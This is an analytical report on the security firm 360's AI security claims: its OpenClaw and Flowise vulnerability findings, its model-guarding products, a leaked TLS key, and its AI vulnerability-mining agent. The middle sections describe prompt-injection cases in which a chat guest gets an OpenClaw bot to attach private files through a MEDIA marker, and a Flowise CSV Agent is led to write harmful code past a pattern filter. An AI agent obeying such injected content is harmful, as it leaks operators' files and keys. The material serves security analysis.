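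At 1,000 guesses a second, trying every code would take less than 17 minutes. 360 says only that its own attack took an acceptable time. The attack obtained a token that gave administrator access, including the power to change settings or run commands. It mainly threatens servers on the open internet, because browsers prevent web pages from forging certain headers. Using the address of the actual network connection would have closed this gap. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026) describes a comparable weakness in OpenClaw, where fake device tokens let attackers get around the limit on password guesses. Version 2026.3.31 fixed it.

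### How OpenClaw's founder responded

The clearest public endorsement of 360's OpenClaw work is an email from the project's founder, Peter Steinberger, though the account of the email comes from 360. Gu (2026), in *OpenClaw创始人回信确认360独家发现漏洞*, reported in March that Steinberger had confirmed a flaw that only 360 had found. It involved WebSocket connections that OpenClaw accepted before checking a login. According to the article, an attacker could take control of the gateway, the central service through which OpenClaw works, or crash the system.

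VulnCheck's public advisory *OpenClaw < 2026.3.28* describes a similar but milder flaw, which lets an attacker open unlimited connections before logging in and so block legitimate users. It mentions no way to take control. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32068 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) credits the discovery to Wang Dong of Topsec AlphaLab, part of another Chinese security company. The two flaws may be different, or two teams may have found the same one. If they are the same, the advisory supports neither 360's claim that it alone found the flaw nor its claim that attackers could take control.

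*OpenClaw MEDIA* (Gong, 2026), a report that led to an open dispute, described how an ordinary member of a group chat could obtain files from the computer running an OpenClaw bot. The attacker asked the bot to write a line containing a MEDIA marker and a file's location. After the model finished its reply, OpenClaw processed that line and attached the file to the chat. This step did not count as using a tool, so it worked even when the owner had forbidden every tool. Gong obtained complete conversation histories and keys to paid model services. The post does not mention 360, but Gong is listed first among 360's contributors to the agent report, and 360 later announced the flaw as its own discovery.

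By Gong's account, the report was submitted on 21 March 2026, Steinberger changed the code the next day, and the fix was released on 23 March. The project then closed the report as "not a vulnerability, out of scope" and did not tell Gong about the fix. OpenClaw assumes that the people who operate an installation are trustworthy, and GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) restates this assumption. However, the attacker in Gong's report was a guest in a chat and had no operator access. The quick code change suggests that the developers saw a problem, despite how the project classified the report.

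360 announced the flaw on 30 March, a week after the fix. CnTechPost's *Chinese cybersecurity firm 360 uncovers high-severity vulnerability in OpenClaw* (2026) repeated 360's figure of more than 170,000 publicly accessible installations at risk. Some of these may not have been vulnerable, since the attack needed an outdated version and a bot in a group chat that the attacker could join.

### Flowise and the limits of patching

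Flowise's developers responded more favourably to 360's audit and confirmed all but one of the reported flaws, but at least seven of the confirmed flaws were still open in late June 2026. The company text in 财经网 does not identify the flaws individually, so outsiders can't easily match them to later fixes.

Flowise's security fixes are relevant to 360's claim that OpenClaw's weaknesses are "fundamentally unsolvable" through isolated patches. Flowise's CSV Agent has a model write Python code to analyse spreadsheets, and an attacker could prompt it to write harmful code. Zero Day Initiative announced a fix for this in June in *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). In September, it announced a fix for another such flaw in the same component in *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). The developers had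 tried to block dangerous code by searching for forbidden patterns, but GitLab lists several ways around that filter in versions up to 3.1.2, including replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets.

OpenClaw's handling of media files had a similar series of flaws. In February, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25475* (2026) described a flaw that let an agent send out any file on the system through the MEDIA marker. A month later, GitLab's *GHSA-jjgj-cpp9-cvpv* (2026) reported that a malicious tool could do much the same by including the marker in its results. Gong's report followed in March. OSV's *CVE-2026-41389* (2026) then described another file-reading flaw, which appeared in version 2026.4.7, after the flaw Gong reported had been fixed.

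These repeats support 360's criticism of narrow fixes, but they don't show that patching in general can't work. The approval flaw, the missing logins and the pairing-code limit can all be fixed with straightforward code changes. A patch can also address a whole group of attacks if it restricts what the agent may do, whatever the model writes. OpenClaw's developers reasoned this way in OSV's *GHSA-gfg9-5357-hv4c*, which concerns audio files in web chats. They called prompt injection "a delivery mechanism" and said the actual failure was a missing check on which files the program could read.

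360 also argues that once attackers control what the model reads, isolation no longer helps. That is overstated, because a hijacked agent still can't send out a file that its sandbox stops it from reading. Isolation offers less protection when the task requires sensitive access. An assistant that reads private email and sends replies needs both permissions that an attacker would use to steal a message, and no patch can remove them without removing the feature.

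## What does 360 sell to test and protect large models, and how have its claims held up?

360's main product for protecting large models is the Large Model Guard (大模型安全卫士). Hu Zhenquan described it at a conference in Kunming in September 2025 as a package of four agents, 环球网 reported. One checks a model's output for false information, sensitive statements and rule violations. Another tries to stop attackers from hijacking a customer's agents or making them exceed their permissions. A third scans the customer's AI software for flaws and audits its code. The last uses data from past cases to predict threats and suggest responses.

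360's slogan for this approach is 以模制模, roughly "using models to control models". A model can recognise harmful requests that a list of banned words would miss. But the text being checked may mislead the model, and 360's descriptions of the Guard don't explain how it handles that.

At the same conference, 360 and China Telecom's Yunnan branch launched a security platform for businesses whose AI services cross borders. Hu said such services must follow different regions' content rules and China's rules on cross-border data. In this market, "content security" includes legal and political compliance.

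### How the filter and the testing platform work

*人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）*, a white paper led by the telecoms company China Unicom, gives more technical detail. Huawei, Baidu, 360 and eight other organisations helped write it, and it presents many of their own products, so it isn't an independent assessment. The part on 360 covers a content filter called Zhidun (智盾) and a testing platform called Zhijian (智鉴), whose functions overlap with the Guard's.

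Zhidun checks each user message before the main model receives it. It refuses "red line" questions, sends sensitive ones to a separate model that writes a safe reply, and lets harmless ones through. It then checks the main model's answer and cuts the answer off if it finds a violation. This second check could catch a jailbreak whose prompt looked harmless.

Such a filter can fail by letting harmful text through or by blocking harmless text, and making it stricter usually reduces the first error but increases the second. A buyer would need both error rates to judge the filter. In its descriptions, 360 gives neither rate and doesn't identify the test questions.

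Zhijian examines computing infrastructure, development environments, online model services and agent applications. For online services, it looks for programs that accept network connections, such as Ray and Ollama, and identifies them by characteristic "fingerprints". It then runs proof-of-concept tests, which try a known attack to see whether it works. In July 2025 the platform had more than 30 fingerprints and 70 tests.

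In a development environment, Zhijian lists the model-related components a project uses and checks them against a library of known flaws. It then gives the customer detailed results and advice on repairs. China Unicom says the library covers more than 1,000 kinds of component and 500 flaws, but doesn't explain how the platform tests agents.

A scan like this is useful because users often run old versions or leave services exposed. But it won't find a flaw that nobody has recorded, and its library needs constant updating. By May 2026, OpenClaw alone had published more security advisories than Zhijian's library held ten months earlier.

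The white paper includes no sample report from a Zhijian assessment and no count of what the platform has found for customers. It gives more specific results for AIcert, a testing platform from Zhejiang University. AIcert's developers report testing 16 large models for China's internet regulator and finding 26 framework flaws in a rail system, seven of them high-risk. These figures are also self-reported, but they give a buyer some idea of what the tests find.

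### The white paper of November 2025

360's *Large Model Security White Paper* (大模型安全白皮书) recommends two kinds of protection. "Bolt-on" security, which the Guard provides, sits outside the model and can react quickly to new threats. "Platform-native" security is built into the products around the model, such as a company's knowledge base, its platform for building and running agents, and the program its staff use. 环球网 reported that Hu compared bolt-on security to a bodyguard and platform-native security to armour.

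Combining them makes technical sense because a filter that sees only messages can't add a missing login check or remove an agent's access to private files, and many of the flaws 360 found in agents were of that kind. *Security of large models crucial to bolster AI application* (Fan, 2025) lists government, finance and manufacturing as intended customers for both.

The white paper's figure of 281 flaws, 177 of them specific to large models, comes from a national public test of Chinese AI products. It gives some indication of the state of those products, but it doesn't measure how well 360's tools find or stop attacks.

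### The private key in Security Claw's installer

On 14 March 2026, 360 released Security Claw (安全龙虾, "security lobster"), a program that installs OpenClaw agents with one click. Within a day, people who had unpacked the installer were discussing a secret key inside it.

The key belonged to a web certificate covering myclaw.360.cn and every address one level below it. When a program opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate with its name and a public key, then proves that it holds the matching private key. Anyone else with the private key can impersonate that server. In *360 Shipped Its Wildcard TLS Private Key Inside a Public Installer*, Feng reports finding the certificate and key in plain text in a folder named "credentials".

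A security blogger known as Qiufeng at Weishui checked whether the key was real. In the RSA system, a private key and its certificate share a large number called the modulus. Qiufeng extracted the modulus from both files and found that they matched. Feng repeated the check and got the same result. The internet intelligence company DomainTools also confirmed the match in *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026).

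The certificate dated from 12 March and was due to expire in April 2027. Public certificate logs show that 360 obtained a replacement with a new key on 16 March. According to Qiufeng, the old certificate's status changed to "revoked" at 08:07 UTC the same day.

The revocation didn't take effect everywhere at once. When Feng queried the certificate's status at 22:14 that day, the status service returned a stored answer from 15 March that still listed it as good. Three servers behind the service gave conflicting answers. Most browsers also accept a certificate if they can't reach the status service, so an attacker who controls the connection can get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the query.

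The news site Coinlive relayed 360's reply from another outlet. 360 said it had mistakenly packed the certificate for an internal domain into the installer. It said the domain pointed to 127.0.0.1, the user's own machine, and offered no service to outsiders. It also said it had asked for the certificate to be revoked and that ordinary users were not affected. 360 accepted that someone could in theory have intercepted connections during the leak, but considered the practical risk limited.

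DomainTools described much more serious dangers, including fake updates, stolen conversations and altered AI answers. It assumed that Security Claw used these addresses to reach 360's cloud servers, and did not consider that they might lead back to the user's own machine. If 360's account is right, most of those dangers don't apply. The one service address that DomainTools cites has an unusual port number, 19798, which could be used by a local service as well as a remote one.

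The local address did not remove the risk entirely. A computer has to look up the address for myclaw.360.cn, and an attacker on the same public Wi-Fi may be able to send back a false one. The program would then connect to the attacker's machine, which could use the leaked key to present a valid certificate. The attacker would receive anything the program meant to send to its local service, possibly including login details or keys to paid models. 360's claim that ordinary users were unaffected is therefore too strong, although neither Feng nor DomainTools reported an actual attack.

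The cause is also uncertain. DomainTools thought the most plausible explanation was that an automated build process had picked up the files by accident, which fits 360's account. But a program that serves encrypted web pages on the user's own computer needs a private key there. If Security Claw used the certificate for this purpose, its design required giving every customer the same key. Creating a separate key during each installation would have avoided that.

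Three months later, Zhou warned companies about agents like the one Security Claw installs. 王 reports in *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos* that 360 left OpenClaw out of its own workplace AI platform because of its cost and uncertain safety limits. Zhou called open-ended agents highly dangerous inside a company network because nobody can foresee which tools they will use.

### What the mining agent's totals count

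In April 2026, 360 said its vulnerability-mining agent had found nearly 1,000 flaws, and that China's two national databases and the affected developers had confirmed more than 50 high-risk ones, according to 环球网. By 24 June, 360's total had more than tripled to 3,432, while the number of confirmed flaws had roughly doubled to 105.

The low share of confirmed flaws doesn't mean the others are false. Regulators and developers need time to review reports, and 360 may not have submitted all its findings. 360 also says each find is "confirmed", not merely suspected, because the agents test it in a sandbox. A working attack is good evidence of a flaw, but others can't check the attacks unless 360 shares them.

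Accounts also differ on how many of the 105 flaws were high-risk. CBINEWS reports that regulators confirmed all of them as high-risk. 李 (2026), in *让Agent挖漏洞*, gives the same total but describes only some as high-risk. Neither article lists the flaws. In *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters said it could not verify the totals.

The Microsoft flaws are easier to assess because they are in named products from an outside developer. The Windows flaw could give an attacker the highest level of control over a computer. The Office flaw, which had the top severity rating, could let an attacker take over a computer when its user opened an ordinary document. In June Zhou said that Microsoft had recognised both flaws, along with one in Excel that had gone unnoticed for ten years.

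The evidence here for these credits, the email from OpenClaw's founder and the confirmations from Flowise comes from 360's own statements. But a credit from a developer is a much more precise claim than a total of 3,432, because the developer can confirm or deny it. It would support the individual find but wouldn't show how many of the agent's other reports were correct.

### Zhou's comparison with Mythos

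Anthropic introduced the AI model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Zhou called Tulongfeng "China's version of Mythos" and claimed that it matched Mythos at finding flaws and was better in some respects.

Zhou also conceded that Chinese models were 20% to 30% behind in basic capability. 360 tries to compensate by supplementing a weaker model with tools, databases of flaws and the experience of 360's security staff. In an illustration that Li quotes, a model that scores 80 alone might reach 90 with this support. Those scores don't come from a published test.

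The approach is plausible, since a model can do more when other software lets it run code and check its guesses. But according to 李, Zhou bases the claim of equality on Tulongfeng's ability to find the three main types of flaw. Two systems that can both find these types may still differ greatly in how many flaws they find, how hard those flaws are to detect and how often they raise false alarms.

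The published totals can't settle the question either. In *Qihoo 360*, a summary of a Forbes report, Antipov (2026) says that Mythos's users had found more than 6,000 flaws of high or critical severity. 李 reports more than 10,000 by May, over 99% of them still unpatched. 360's total of 3,432 has no breakdown by severity. More than 200 organisations had joined Anthropic's programme by May, so its count partly reflects how many people were looking and how much code they had. A fair comparison would require running both systems on the same programs with the same budget and having outsiders check the results.

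Foreign researchers may struggle to arrange such a test. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic's Mythos*, described overseas access to 360's tools as unclear. 360 is offering them first to Chinese infrastructure operators and technology companies through a programme called 磐石之盾 (roughly "Rock Shield"). The programme's first members include the operating-system makers UnionTech and Kylin, which could eventually publish their own evidence.

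Zhou's estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models may already be out of date. Antipov cites tests by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was better at finding flaws than the Claude models then available. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said in August that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Better Chinese models could also improve 360's system, but these results don't show how well Tulongfeng itself performs.

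### State reporting and US sanctions

A tool that finds unknown flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so it matters who learns of the flaws first. Under Chinese regulations in force since September 2021, makers of network products must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The rules encourage outside researchers to report flaws too, but don't set them the same deadline. They also forbid anyone to give details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. 360 is therefore allowed to tell Microsoft about an unpublished flaw in Windows, but not to tell a foreign research group.

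Much of the concern about 360 involves CNNVD, the national vulnerability database whose ID numbers appear throughout 360's OpenClaw report. China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, runs the database. According to Antipov, Dakota Cary of Georgetown University found in earlier research that 360 had passed at least 35 flaws a year through this system. Cary worries that the authorities delay publishing some flaws, which hackers working for the state could use in the meantime. An AI system that finds more flaws would increase the supply of flaws available to them. 360 itself says it has reported a total of 250,000 flaws to regulators over the years.

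The US blacklisted 360 in 2020, long before Tulongfeng, so American companies need a special licence to supply it with technology covered by US export rules. Antipov also mentions a 2025 report in which the House committee on China said that 360 leads a national centre for military-civil cooperation in cybersecurity. The Pentagon counts the company as part of China's defence industry.

These are official American assessments of 360's ties to the state, and they don't show that anyone used a particular flaw from 360 in an attack. But Zhou, who belongs to China's top political advisory body, has said little to ease the concern. According to AsiaOne, he called such AI a national strategic asset that could protect infrastructure and also provide an offensive advantage.

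360 did not comment for the Forbes report. In June, Zhou defended the project by arguing that China faced "one-way transparency" if Americans could scan its systems with Mythos while Chinese companies had nothing comparable. That is a reason for China to have such a tool, but it doesn't address Cary's concern about delayed disclosure. 360 could address it by publishing, for each flaw, the dates on which it told the state database and the developer. Comparing these with the patch date would show whether the authorities knew of the flaw before the developer did.
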